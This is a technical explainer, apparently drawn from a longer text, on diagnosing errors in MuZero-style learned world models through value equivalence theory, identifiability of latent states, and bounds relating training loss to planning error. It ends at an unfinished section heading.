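# Tracing errors in MuZero-style world models whose latent states have no ground truth

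## What does MuZero learn, and why is there no true version of its latent model?

MuZero is a reinforcement learning algorithm that researchers at the AI company DeepMind published in 2019. It plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games by looking ahead, without being given the rules. It learns a model of what its actions lead to and searches inside that model. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched with a perfect simulator of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero in the three board games without such a simulator and set a new state of the art across 57 Atari games.

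The usual way to find which part of an agent caused a bad move is to replace the suspect part with a perfect one and see whether the failure goes away. Engineers can't run this test directly on MuZero's learned model because the latent states it learns have no ground truth, so there is no perfect version to swap in.

### Values and Bellman updates

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of an agent acting in an environment. At time $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the agent picks an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Often the agent sees only an observation $o_t$, such as a frame from a video game.

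A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \;\middle|\; s_t = s, \pi\right]$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. MuZero uses 0.997 in Atari, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 74% of an immediate one.

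Values obey a recursion called the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The Bellman update uses the same relation as a recipe. It takes any guess $v$ at the values and replaces it with

$$(B^{\pi} v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s')\right]$$

With $\gamma$ below 1, repeating the update makes the guess converge to $V^{\pi}$. The formula depends on the environment only through $R$ and $T$, so an agent whose model supplies substitutes for both can compute values without interacting with the environment. This is the basic idea of planning with a model.

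### The three functions

Papers on MuZero often write $s$ for both the environment's state and the agent's internal one, which makes it easy to confuse the two, and the difference matters here. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) uses $s$ for the environment's state and $z$ for the latent state, the block of numbers inside the agent on which its model operates. The formulas below use the same notation.

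MuZero's model has three parts, all neural networks:

- The encoder turns real observations into a latent state: $z_t^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$.
- The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward: $(z_t^{k+1}, u_t^k) = g(z_t^k, a_{t+k})$.
- The policy and value heads read a policy and a value from a latent state: $(p_t^k, v_t^k) = f(z_t^k)$.

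The subscript is the real time step at which the encoder ran, and the superscript is the number of times $g$ has run since. A latent state with $k \geq 1$ is an unrolled latent state. In Atari, the encoder receives the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions, and it outputs a 6×6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. The model gets no further observations, so it must predict all later steps from those numbers and the actions passed to $g$.

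### One pass of the search

Before each move, MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible action sequences. The root holds $z_t^0$, and every other node holds an unrolled latent state. Each pass, called a simulation, has three stages.

It starts with selection. From the root, the search moves down the tree by picking at each node the action that maximises

$$\bar{Q}(z,a) + P(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(z,b) + c_2 + 1}{c_2}\right)$$

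Here $\bar{Q}$ is the average value found so far for the action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $N$ counts visits, and $P$ is the prior that the policy head outputs at that node. Schrittwieser and colleagues set $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$, so the last bracket stays close to 1.25 in searches of ordinary size. The prior has a lot of influence. At a node with 100 visits, an untried action with a prior of 0.5 gets a bonus of about 6.3, while one with a prior of 0.01 gets about 0.13. An action already tried with a decent average value will easily beat the second.

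When selection reaches an action that the search has not yet tried at that node, expansion follows. The search runs the dynamics function once to produce a new latent state and a reward, then runs the heads once on the new state. During backup, the search adds the predicted rewards along the path to the new node's predicted value, discounting each term by its distance, and uses the result to update the average $Q$ of every action on the way back to the root.

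MuZero does this 50 times per move in Atari and 800 times in board games. It then picks a real action with a probability that depends on how often the search visited each action at the root. This is the behaviour policy, which collects the training data. The search uses the rules of the game only to mask illegal moves at the root. Deeper in the tree, it can try illegal moves or continue past the end of the game, so the model has to learn to handle both.

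### The training loss

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play from its memory, encodes the observations up to time $t$, and applies the dynamics function $K$ times with the actions that the agent really took. Schrittwieser and colleagues always used $K = 5$. At each step the loss compares the predictions with what happened, or with what the search concluded, at the matching real time step:

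$$L_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \ell^r(r_{t+k}, u_t^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^v(G_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k)\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The reward target $r_{t+k}$ is the reward that the environment actually paid. The policy target $\pi_{t+k}$ is the distribution of visits at the root of the search that the agent ran at time $t+k$. The value target is a sum of real rewards for $n$ steps, topped up with the value $\nu$ that a later search estimated:

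$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

In Atari, $n$ is 10. In board games, the target is the final result. The last term of the loss penalises large values of $\theta$, which contains all the weights of the three functions.

Training adjusts all three functions together by sending the error at every step back through the whole chain, and no term of the loss measures any one of them separately. For example, if the value prediction at step 4 is wrong, the correction reaches the value head, each of the four applications of $g$, and the encoder.

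The latent state itself does not appear in the loss. Schrittwieser and colleagues require the rewards, values and policies predicted from the hidden state (their name for the latent state) to be accurate. They do not require the hidden state to match the environment's true state or to hold enough information to reconstruct the observation, and they write that it has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) likewise note in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* that the dynamics function learns only from errors in predicted rewards, values and policies, and never from a comparison with a future observation or hidden state.

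This was a deliberate choice, because earlier models that predicted every pixel spent most of their capacity on detail that made no difference to the decision. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) remark in *MuZero*, a plain-language account of the work, that it is more useful to know that an umbrella will keep you dry than to model the pattern of the raindrops. The drawback is that there is no longer anything to compare a latent state with. The next section covers value equivalence, the theory behind models like MuZero.

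### Oracle substitution, where it works

Oracle substitution means replacing a learned component with a perfect one and measuring how much of the failure disappears. Some agents have a learned model that predicts the environment's own state, such as the joint angles and velocities of a simulated robot. The model takes a state and an action and returns a state, as the physics simulator does, so an engineer can swap in the simulator without changing the planner, the reward function or anything else. If the agent scores 60 with the learned model and 95 with the simulator, the model's errors lowered its score by 35 points, given the rest of the agent as it stands.

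Lutter, Hasenclever and Byravan (2021) used this comparison in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* to find out which design choices matter when training a dynamics model. They trained models on five domains of the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks, and compared each with planning in the simulator itself. A learned model's states can also match the simulator's closely enough to check single predictions. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) loaded states generated by the learned model into the MuJoCo physics simulator to get the true next state. The researchers had to fill in one missing number with a zero and clip some extreme values, but the simulator otherwise accepted almost any state the model produced.

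*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which policies for a walking robot were trained inside learned simulators and then run in a physics engine. At most 0.2% of 512 episodes in the learned simulators ended in a fall, but the robot fell in all 80 episodes in the physics engine. Because the policies were the same in both, the disagreement is the simulators' error. The likely source is the training data, since none of its 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall.

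Even without a perfect substitute for ground truth, it helps if people can look at what the model imagines. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) describes an agent that walked towards an apple and stopped short of it. To find out whether the dynamics model or the reward model was to blame, the researchers looked through the imagined futures that the agent had rejected. The agent reached the apple in some of them, but the reward model had given those futures no credit.

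### Why the simulator does not fit MuZero

AlphaZero's search tree holds real board positions, which a simulator updates and a neural network evaluates. MuZero put a learned model where that simulator used to be, so it may seem that one could test the model by putting the simulator back. The two functions have different inputs and outputs, however. With $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of environment states, $\mathcal{Z}$ for the set of latent states and $\mathcal{A}$ for the actions, and taking a deterministic game for simplicity,

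$$\text{simulator}: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \mathcal{S} \times \mathbb{R} \qquad\qquad g: \mathcal{Z} \times \mathcal{A} \to \mathcal{Z} \times \mathbb{R}$$

MuZero's latent state for chess is an 8×8 grid with 256 numbers per square, and its heads need these 16,384 numbers as input. A chess simulator can compute where every piece stands after a knight move, but not what these numbers should be.

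Latent states can't be translated back into environment states, because the encoder generally has no inverse. It may give two screens the same latent state if they differ only in something irrelevant to play, and an unrolled latent state may not match the encoder's output for any screen. Environment states can be translated into latent states by encoding the simulator's next observation, but the encoder may itself be a source of the error.

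### Relabelling the latent states

One might still hope that a correct latent state exists and is merely hard to find. A short argument rules this out.

Take a trained MuZero with encoder $h$, dynamics function $g$ and heads $f$, and write $g_z$ and $g_u$ for the latent state and the reward that $g$ returns. Let $\phi$ be any invertible map on latent states, that is, any rule that renames each of them without giving two the same name. Build a second agent:

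$$h'(o) = \phi(h(o)), \qquad g'_z(z,a) = \phi\big(g_z(\phi^{-1}(z), a)\big)$$

$$g'_u(z,a) = g_u(\phi^{-1}(z), a), \qquad f'(z) = f(\phi^{-1}(z))$$

The second agent's latent state is the renamed version of the first agent's at every step. This holds after encoding, by the definition of $h'$. If it holds after $k$ steps, the second agent is at $\phi(z^k)$. Its dynamics function undoes the renaming to get $z^k$, applies $g_z$ to get $z^{k+1}$, and renames the result to get $\phi(z^{k+1})$. So it also holds after $k+1$ steps, and by induction at every depth. The reward output and the heads undo the renaming first, so both agents predict the same rewards, values and policies.

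The tree search uses only those predictions and visit counts, so both agents build the same tree and choose the same move when given the same random draws. They also fit the reward, value and policy targets equally well on any data. Yet their latent states can differ in every number, and neither the environment nor those targets give any reason to prefer one set over the other.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor four steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1. Its encoder outputs the distance, 4, its dynamics function subtracts 1 for each step forward, and its value head computes $\gamma^{z-1}$. A second agent has the same model, but with each latent state $z$ relabeled as $\phi(z) = 100 - 10z$. Its encoder outputs 60, its dynamics function adds 10 for each step forward, and its value head converts the result back to $z$ before applying the same formula. After one step forward, the first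 agent's latent state is 3 and the second's is 70, and both predict a value of $\gamma^2$. Neither is the true latent state, because the two models make the same predictions. The size of an error also depends on the labeling. If the first agent's dynamics function wrongly returned 3.5, it would be off by 0.5, while the same mistake in the second agent would return 65 and be off by 5.

Two details of MuZero's training narrow the choice of $\phi$. The penalty on large weights favours some namings over others, and Schrittwieser and colleagues also rescale each latent state so that its numbers lie between 0 and 1. A complicated $\phi$ might also need a bigger network than the agent has. These constraints still leave many possible namings, because the 256 planes in the latent state can be reordered, along with the matching weights, without changing the penalty or the rescaling. There are more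 than $10^{506}$ such orderings, and the one a training run ends up with depends on its random starting weights.

Researchers who study world models in general call this the problem of identifiability, which concerns what aspects of a model the data can determine. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, describe two models of a tabletop that store a red and a blue block in opposite slots and still make identical predictions and decisions. They conclude that one should aim to recover a model up to an agreed set of harmless changes, and that exact recovery is rarely the right goal.

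Extra assumptions can shrink that set. According to *DSReg* (2026), LeJEPA, a method that trains a model to predict its own representations, recovers the world's hidden variables up to a linear transformation if those variables follow a Gaussian distribution. The paper's own method recovers them up to order and sign. These results don't carry over to MuZero, because its loss contains no term of this kind and its encoder may have discarded some of those variables. They also cover only part of what an engineer would need, since *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) notes that its guarantee concerns the state and that the response to actions "must still be learned".

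The environment may have a good simulator. Go has rules and Atari has an emulator, and these supply true rewards and, for any given policy, true values. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains a reference value for each pair of state and action by resetting a simulator to the recorded state, taking the action, and following the agent's policy to the end of the episode, repeating this 100 times. The same method can check a prediction that MuZero makes three steps into its search. If the predicted value is 0.9 and the true one is 0.2, the prediction is wrong, and renaming the latent states won't change that. But the simulator cannot supply the correct $z^1$, $z^2$ or $z^3$ that would show whether the encoder, one of the three applications of $g$, or the value head went wrong.

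## What counts as a model error when only values have to be right?

MuZero's latent states have no true version to compare them with. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) proposes comparing the results of planning instead. A model passes if planning with it gives the same numbers as planning with the environment, for the policies and value estimates that the planner will use. No other difference between the model and the environment counts as an error.

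### The definition, and a wrong transition with the right value

Let $B^{\pi}$ be the Bellman update in the environment, and $\hat{B}^{\pi}$ the same update computed with the model's rewards and transition probabilities. Pick a set $\Pi$ of policies and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions, where a function is any rule that assigns a number to each state. The model is value-equivalent to the environment with respect to these two sets if

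$$\hat{B}^{\pi} v = B^{\pi} v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

This condition depends on the transition probabilities only through the expected value of $v$ at the next state. A model can therefore be wrong about where an action leads and still satisfy it, as long as that expected value is correct.

Suppose that in state $s_0$ the action $x$ always leads to state C and pays no reward. The model instead predicts state A or state B with equal chance, and never C. The model's update then differs from the environment's by

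$$\gamma\left[\tfrac{1}{2}v(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}v(B) - v(C)\right]$$

Let A be worth 10 and C be worth 5, whatever the agent does later. In B, the agent can pass, which makes B worth 0, or capture a piece, which makes B worth 4.

| Policy in B | A | B | C | True value of the next state | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Capture | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The model gives zero probability to the only outcome that ever occurs. Its prediction is still exactly right for a policy that passes in B, but it is off by 2 for a policy that captures there. If $\Pi$ contains only policies that pass in B, there is no error to trace. The claim "the model is wrong about action $x$" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the policies and functions it applies to.

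This matters for debugging because an agent's policy changes during training. Once the agent learns to capture in B, a previously harmless transition starts to distort its plans, and an engineer may find no recent change in the dynamics function to explain it.

MuZero's dynamics function returns a single latent state, so it can't mix A and B, but it can do something similar by returning a latent state that matches none of the three and to which the value head assigns a value of 5. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for training goal-reaching agents on recorded data, relies on the same freedom. Its predicted state only has to lie on the correct level set of the value function, which is the set of all states with the same value as the true next state.

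This test compares only values, so relabelling the latent states doesn't change the result. However, Grimm and colleagues assume that the agent already knows the environment's state, and they leave open how the theory applies when the agent has to learn a representation from observations. In MuZero, a failed comparison doesn't show which of the encoder, dynamics function and value head is at fault, and a comparison may pass because two errors cancel.

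### How quickly more policies and functions pin the model down

Adding a policy or a function to the sets that define value equivalence adds a condition, so the class of value-equivalent models can shrink but not grow. The true model is always in the class because it satisfies every condition. If the sets include all policies and all functions, it is the only model in the class.

This follows from applying the update to two kinds of function under a policy that always chooses action $a$. For the function that is 0 everywhere, the result in state $s$ is the reward $R(s,a)$. For a function that is 1 in a single state $s'$ and 0 elsewhere, the result is $R(s,a) + \gamma T(s' \mid s,a)$. Subtracting the first result from the second and dividing by $\gamma$ gives the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. Repeating this for every state and action recovers all the rewards and transition probabilities,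 so a model that matches all of these updates must have the same rewards and transitions as the environment. In the example above, the function that is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere gives $\gamma$ in the environment and 0 in the model, which exposes the wrong transition.

One policy per action and as many independent functions as there are states are enough to determine every transition. This is because a model that passes for two functions also passes for any weighted sum of them whose weights add up to 1, and for every weighted sum if the model's rewards are right. Policies combine in a similar way within each state.

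For smaller sets, Grimm and colleagues prove a bound on how much freedom remains. Assume finitely many states and actions and known rewards. Take $m$ policies whose action probabilities are linearly independent in every state, and $k$ linearly independent functions. The set of value-equivalent transition tables then has dimension at most

$$|\mathcal{S}|\left(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\right)$$

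The dimension is the number of quantities that can still vary independently. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 state-action pairs. Each has 10 next-state probabilities that must add up to 1, so 9 of them are free, for a total of 360. Four independent policies and five independent functions give 20 combinations to test, which leave at most $10 \times (40 - 20) = 200$ dimensions free. More than half of the model could therefore be wrong without affecting any of those combinations.

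The bound is somewhat loose because it ignores the rule that probabilities add up to 1. If no combination of the five functions is constant across states, that rule adds one more constraint for each pair, and 160 dimensions remain. Too few policies leave a larger gap. With a single deterministic policy and all ten independent functions, the model has to be right only about the action the policy chooses in each state. The other three actions are unconstrained in all 10 states, which leaves $3 \times 10 \times 9 = 270$ of the 360 dimensions free. A tree search depends on those unconstrained entries because it tries actions that the current policy would not take.

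In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) ask the reverse question of when an agent's values determine the transitions. In a maze with one goal, the best achievable value of a square is $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is its distance from the goal. Two squares at the same distance have the same value, so values alone can't show which of them an action leads to. If the rewards give every state a different value and the environment is deterministic, one goal is enough. In the three-state example, a model that had to predict a single next state would have to predict C, because only C has a value of 5. When transitions are random, the theory requires goals that span the state space, so there must be at least as many goals as states.

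Fewer goals sometimes worked in practice. In three versions of a small grid world called Four Rooms, Letcher and colleagues recovered the transitions almost perfectly from 1 goal when moves were deterministic, 4 when wind disturbed them, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. These results don't carry over to MuZero's latent model, because MuZero learns values for one reward function and the method recovers transitions between states that the researcher can already list.

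### Looking further ahead

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, extend the definition from one Bellman update to $k$ updates in a row. A model is order-$k$ equivalent if

$$(\hat{B}^{\pi})^k v = (B^{\pi})^k v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

The original definition is the case $k = 1$. Higher orders compare only the result after $k$ steps, so a model can make errors at earlier steps as long as they cancel by step $k$.

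Consider an environment with two states and one action. The agent alternates between the states, earns 1 when it leaves state 1, and earns nothing when it leaves state 2. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the states are worth 4/3 and 2/3. Now take a model in which the agent never moves, and in which staying in state 1 pays 2/3 per step and staying in state 2 pays 1/3. Every transition in this model is wrong, and so is every reward. Starting from a guess of 0 everywhere, the updates give:

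| Number of updates | Environment (state 1, state 2) | Model (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.667, 0.333 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.25, 0.5 | 1.167, 0.583 |
| Limit | 1.333, 0.667 | 1.333, 0.667 |

The model fails at one and three steps but passes at every even number of steps, because the agent in the environment is then back where it started. This fits Grimm and colleagues' proof that if $k$ divides $K$ and the set of functions is closed under the environment's updates, every order-$k$ equivalent model is also order-$K$ equivalent. The pattern also means that a test at one depth gives little information about the depths between its multiples.

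As $k$ grows, the discount wipes out the influence of the starting function, and both sides converge to the value of the policy. The limit is proper value equivalence, which requires only that

$$\hat{V}^{\pi} = V^{\pi} \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

This condition no longer depends on a set of functions, only on the set of policies $\Pi$. The never-moving model satisfies it for every policy, because there is only one action and hence only one policy. The proper class can therefore contain models other than the true one even when $\Pi$ contains every policy.

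Checking proper equivalence takes only one model update per policy. If that update leaves the policy's true value function unchanged, so that $\hat{B}^{\pi} V^{\pi} = V^{\pi}$, then the model's updates converge to $V^{\pi}$, and the model's value for that policy is right. The proper class tests each policy only against its own value function, whereas the order-one class tests each policy against every function in $\mathcal{V}$, including functions that are not the value function of any policy.

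This leaves the model free to get irrelevant features wrong. *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning* (Alver and Precup, 2023) describes a grid world in which a squirrel has to reach a nut without being caught by a hawk. The state includes the weather, the wind and the position of a cloud, but only the squirrel's position and the hawk's position and direction matter for the task. A model could place the cloud in the same cell after every move and still predict the right values. It would fail an order-one test with all functions, because one of those functions is 1 when the cloud is in any other cell and 0 otherwise.

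However, the cloud is irrelevant only to policies that ignore it. If $\Pi$ includes a policy that runs when the cloud is on the left and hides when it is on the right, the model has to predict the cloud's movements, because that policy's value depends on them.

### What the equivalent models looked like in Four Rooms

In the 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues trained models in a version of Four Rooms with 104 squares. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It goes the intended way 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, and it earns a reward of 1 for entering the upper-right square.

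The researchers trained 120 randomly initialized models for 500,000 steps at each of the orders 1, 30, 40, 50, 60 and infinity. They then wrote each model as a list of rewards and transition probabilities and plotted the lists along the two directions in which they varied most. The trained models covered a larger region at higher orders. The region of models whose best policy also performed well in the real environment grew too, as the theory predicts.

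The plot illustrates the classes but does not measure them. It shows where training ended from 120 starting points, in two of tens of thousands of dimensions, and training reduces the loss without bringing it to exactly zero.

The researchers also picked one properly equivalent model at random and ran the environment's optimal policy in it. Many of the resulting paths moved diagonally between squares, which no action in the environment allows. The errors must balance out, as with A and B in the earlier example, because the model still gives the policy the right value. An engineer who checked this model one transition at a time would find faults all over the grid, but repairing them would not improve the agent's plans.

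Training a model for accurate transitions can make its value predictions worse if it is too small to get everything right. Suppose a model has one adjustable number per state, the probability of staying there, and must split the rest equally between two other states. The true probabilities are 0.5 for staying, 0.4 for the second state and 0.1 for the third. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, sets the probability of staying to 0.5 and gives 0.25 to each of the others. If the second state is worth 1 and the others 0, the predicted value is 0.25 instead of 0.4. Setting the probability of staying to 0.2 makes that probability much less accurate, but it gives the second state its true probability of 0.4, so the predicted value is exact.

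Grimm and colleagues used a construction of this kind in 2020 to prove that maximum likelihood can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available. In their experiments on Four Rooms and on Catch, a simple game about catching a falling object, models trained for value equivalence also led to better policies than models trained by maximum likelihood. The advantage was largest when the models had the least capacity. A lower transition error is therefore poor evidence that one model is better for planning than another.

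### Which policies the model has to get right

The 2021 paper proves that a model with correct values for all deterministic policies is sufficient for planning, meaning that any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. This follows because a Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. A model that gives every deterministic policy its true value also ranks those policies correctly, so the best one in the model is the best one in the environment.

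In Four Rooms, the guarantee covers $4^{104}$ deterministic policies, about $4 \times 10^{62}$, and no training run can test more than a tiny fraction of them. Grimm and colleagues argue that without further information about the environment or the agent, none can safely be left out. An omitted policy might be the only optimal one, and the model might undervalue it.

Omitting a policy that isn't optimal can do damage too. Return to the three-state example and give the agent a second action in $s_0$, called $y$, which leads to a state D worth 6. The model is right about $y$. The agent now has two choices to make, $x$ or $y$ in $s_0$ and pass or capture in B, so there are four deterministic policies. Leaving out the discount, their values in $s_0$ are:

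| Choice in $s_0$ | Choice in B | True value | Model's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | Pass | 5 | 5 |
| $x$ | Capture | 5 | 7 |
| $y$ | Pass | 6 | 6 |
| $y$ | Capture | 6 | 6 |

The model is properly equivalent for three of the four policies, including the optimal ones. It overvalues only the combination of $x$ and capture. But a planner picks the policy with the highest value under the model, so it picks that combination and gets 5 instead of 6. Correct values for the best policy are not enough if the model can overvalue another policy the planner can choose.

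When a model's capacity is limited, it helps to impose only the conditions that the guarantee requires. A model can give the right values for every deterministic policy but the wrong values for a policy that chooses at random, so the set of models that are right for deterministic policies can be larger than the set that are right for all policies. In the Four Rooms environment, Grimm and colleagues restricted the rank of the transition tables, which limits how many linearly independent rows a table can have. Models trained only on deterministic policies outperformed models trained on both deterministic and random policies by a margin that grew as the limit tightened.

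MuZero's training covers much less than either class. Under some simplifying assumptions, its loss bounds the proper equivalence error only for the behaviour policy, so the guarantee for all deterministic policies does not apply to MuZero.

Some researchers use "value-equivalent" in a weaker sense. Alver and Precup count a model as value-equivalent if every policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment, whatever values the model predicts. A model that doubled every reward would qualify, even though its nonzero values would all be off by a factor of two. In the example above, predicting 7 instead of 5 for action $x$ would not be an error in this sense if D were worth 8, because the agent would choose $y$ anyway. The same prediction can meet this standard and violate a stricter one, so anyone who reports a model error has to say which standard it violates.

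### Models that are only nearly equivalent

Trained models never satisfy these conditions exactly. In 2022, Grimm, Barreto and Singh, in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, replaced the equalities with a tolerance $\epsilon$. A model belongs to the approximate order-$k$ class if

$$\max_s \left|(\hat{B}^{\pi})^k v(s) - (B^{\pi})^k v(s)\right| \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

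The proper version of value equivalence requires the model's value of each policy to be within $\epsilon$ of the true value in every state, including states that the agent rarely or never visits.

A value error of at most $\epsilon$ limits how much reward the agent can lose by planning in the model. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in the environment and $\hat{\pi}$ the best policy in the model. Then in every state

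$$V^{\pi^*} \leq \hat{V}^{\pi^*} + \epsilon \leq \hat{V}^{\hat{\pi}} + \epsilon \leq V^{\hat{\pi}} + 2\epsilon$$

The first and last steps use the tolerance, and the middle one holds because $\hat{\pi}$ is the best policy in the model. The agent therefore loses at most $2\epsilon$. The tolerance must hold for both $\pi^*$ and $\hat{\pi}$. In the example with D, the largest value error over all four policies is 2, so the bound on the loss is 4, while the actual loss is 1. Over the three policies that the model values correctly, the error is 0, but the bound does not apply because the policy that the planner chooses is not one of them.

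Small errors in each update can add up to a much larger value error. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains the true value functions of the policies in $\Pi$, an order-$k$ error of $\epsilon$ guarantees a value error of no more than

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1 - \gamma^k}$$

MuZero uses a discount of 0.997 in Atari, which makes this about 333 times the error for $k = 1$ and 67 times for $k = 5$. A one-step error of 0.01 could grow into a value error of 3.3 and a loss of 6.7. Testing five steps at a time doesn't remove the problem, because one-step errors can add up to almost five times their size over five steps.

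A further difficulty is that an agent doesn't know the true value functions and has to use estimates. If these are off by at most $\epsilon_v$, Grimm and colleagues show that the loss from planning is at most

$$\frac{2\left(\epsilon + 2\gamma^k \epsilon_v\right)}{1 - \gamma^k}$$

With $k = 5$ and value estimates off by 0.1, the bound is about 26 even for a model that passes the test on those estimates perfectly. This is a worst case and usually far too loose to certify a real agent. But the bound adds errors in the value estimates to errors in the model, so you can't tell from the size of a planning loss which of the two caused it.

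An agent with a smaller measured error can still perform worse. Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, compared five sizes of one agent on a simulated running task. The size with the smallest Bellman error, computed with the agent's own value estimates, scored 26, while another with about twice that error scored 92.

The approximate theory also covers functions that are not value functions. The bound then grows with the distance between the true value functions and the closest functions one can build from $\mathcal{V}$. Adding functions to $\mathcal{V}$ reduces this distance but also gives the model more conditions to satisfy, and a small model will satisfy each of them less accurately.

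Grimm and colleagues tested this trade-off in Four Rooms with 1 to 19 randomly generated functions and transition tables of different ranks. Some of the lowest-rank models planned better when trained with fewer functions. The choice of training conditions therefore affects which errors a model with limited capacity makes, and adding conditions can make those errors worse.

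## Can the training objective itself be the source of the error?

MuZero can still plan badly when its training loss is as low as it can get. In that case, the encoder, the dynamics function and the heads have all learned to fit the training objective, and retraining any of them with the same loss reproduces the error.

Suppose an agent comes to a junction where turning left gives a reward of 5 and turning right gives 8. It has always turned left, so its model correctly predicts 5 for left, but it predicts 3 for right and has no data to correct the error. The loss is zero because the model predicts every recorded step perfectly. The search compares 5 with 3, so the agent turns left again and adds more data of the same kind. MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the root of its search, which would soon lead the agent to try turning right in this simple case. But a real game has far too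 many action sequences for noise to cover them all.

### What a low loss guarantees

In their 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues worked out what a low MuZero loss does guarantee. They bound the error

$$E = \lVert V^{\pi} - (\hat{B}^{\pi})^K V^{\pi} \rVert$$

Here $\pi$ is the behaviour policy, $\hat{B}^{\pi}$ is the model's Bellman update, and $K$ is the number of dynamics steps in training. The bars stand for the root-mean-square over the states that $\pi$ visits. A model that gives $\pi$ its true value has $E = 0$. The proof uses a simplified MuZero loss $\ell$ with no policy term. This loss sums the squared errors of the predicted values and rewards after $k = 0$ to $K$ dynamics steps.

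The argument has four steps.

1. The average of a squared error is at least the square of the average error. Replacing random rewards and returns with their averages can therefore only lower the loss.
2. No term is negative, so dropping some of them lowers the loss further. The proof keeps all the reward errors and the value errors at $k = 0$ and $k = K$.
3. The value error at $k = 0$ compares the value function with $n$ steps of real reward followed by the same value function. Discounting over $n$ steps shrinks any error in the values by $\gamma^n$, so the value function's distance from $V^{\pi}$ is at most the error at $k = 0$ divided by $1 - \gamma^n$.
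4. The error $E$ is at most a weighted sum of the value function's distance from $V^{\pi}$, the value error at $k = K$ and the reward errors. The terms kept in step 2 limit all of these.

The result is

$$E^2 \leq ab\,\mathbb{E}[\ell], \qquad a = \gamma^K\,\frac{g + \gamma^n}{1 - \gamma^n}, \qquad b = a + K + 2$$

The number $g$ comes from the smoothness assumption that the largest value error in any state is less than $g$ times the root-mean-square error over the visited states. The proof needs this assumption because the model may lead to states that $\pi$ rarely visits. If all the error is in a state that $\pi$ visits once in 10,000 steps, $g$ has to exceed 100. If $\pi$ never visits that state, no finite $g$ satisfies the assumption.

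Even with $g$ close to 1, the guarantee is weak. With MuZero's Atari settings ($\gamma = 0.997$, $K = 5$, $n = 10$), $ab$ is about 4,760, so an average loss of 0.01 only ensures that $E$ is below about 6.9.

The squared errors are a simplification that matters when returns are noisy. MuZero compresses each value with a function that grows roughly like a square root, spreads the result over 601 bins, and trains the value head to predict a probability for each bin. To read out a value, it averages over the bins and undoes the compression. Grimm and colleagues argue that this choice is not essential to MuZero's ideas, but it can bias the learned values. If a state pays 0 or 100 with equal chance, its value is 50. The compression in their implementation maps 0 to 0 and 100 to 10.05. The average, 5.02, converts back to about 32, so a network that minimises this loss perfectly undervalues the state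 by about 18.

The proof also assumes that the search's value estimates equal the value head's. In Atari, the search's estimate has a weight of $0.997^{10}$ in the value target, so about 97% of any error in it passes into the target. If the search's estimate for a state is too high, training pushes the value head toward an estimate that is also too high.

The bound covers only the behaviour policy, which is still the most serious limit. At the junction, $E$ is 0 for the policy that always turns left, even though the prediction for turning right is off by 5.

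### Adding past policies to the loss

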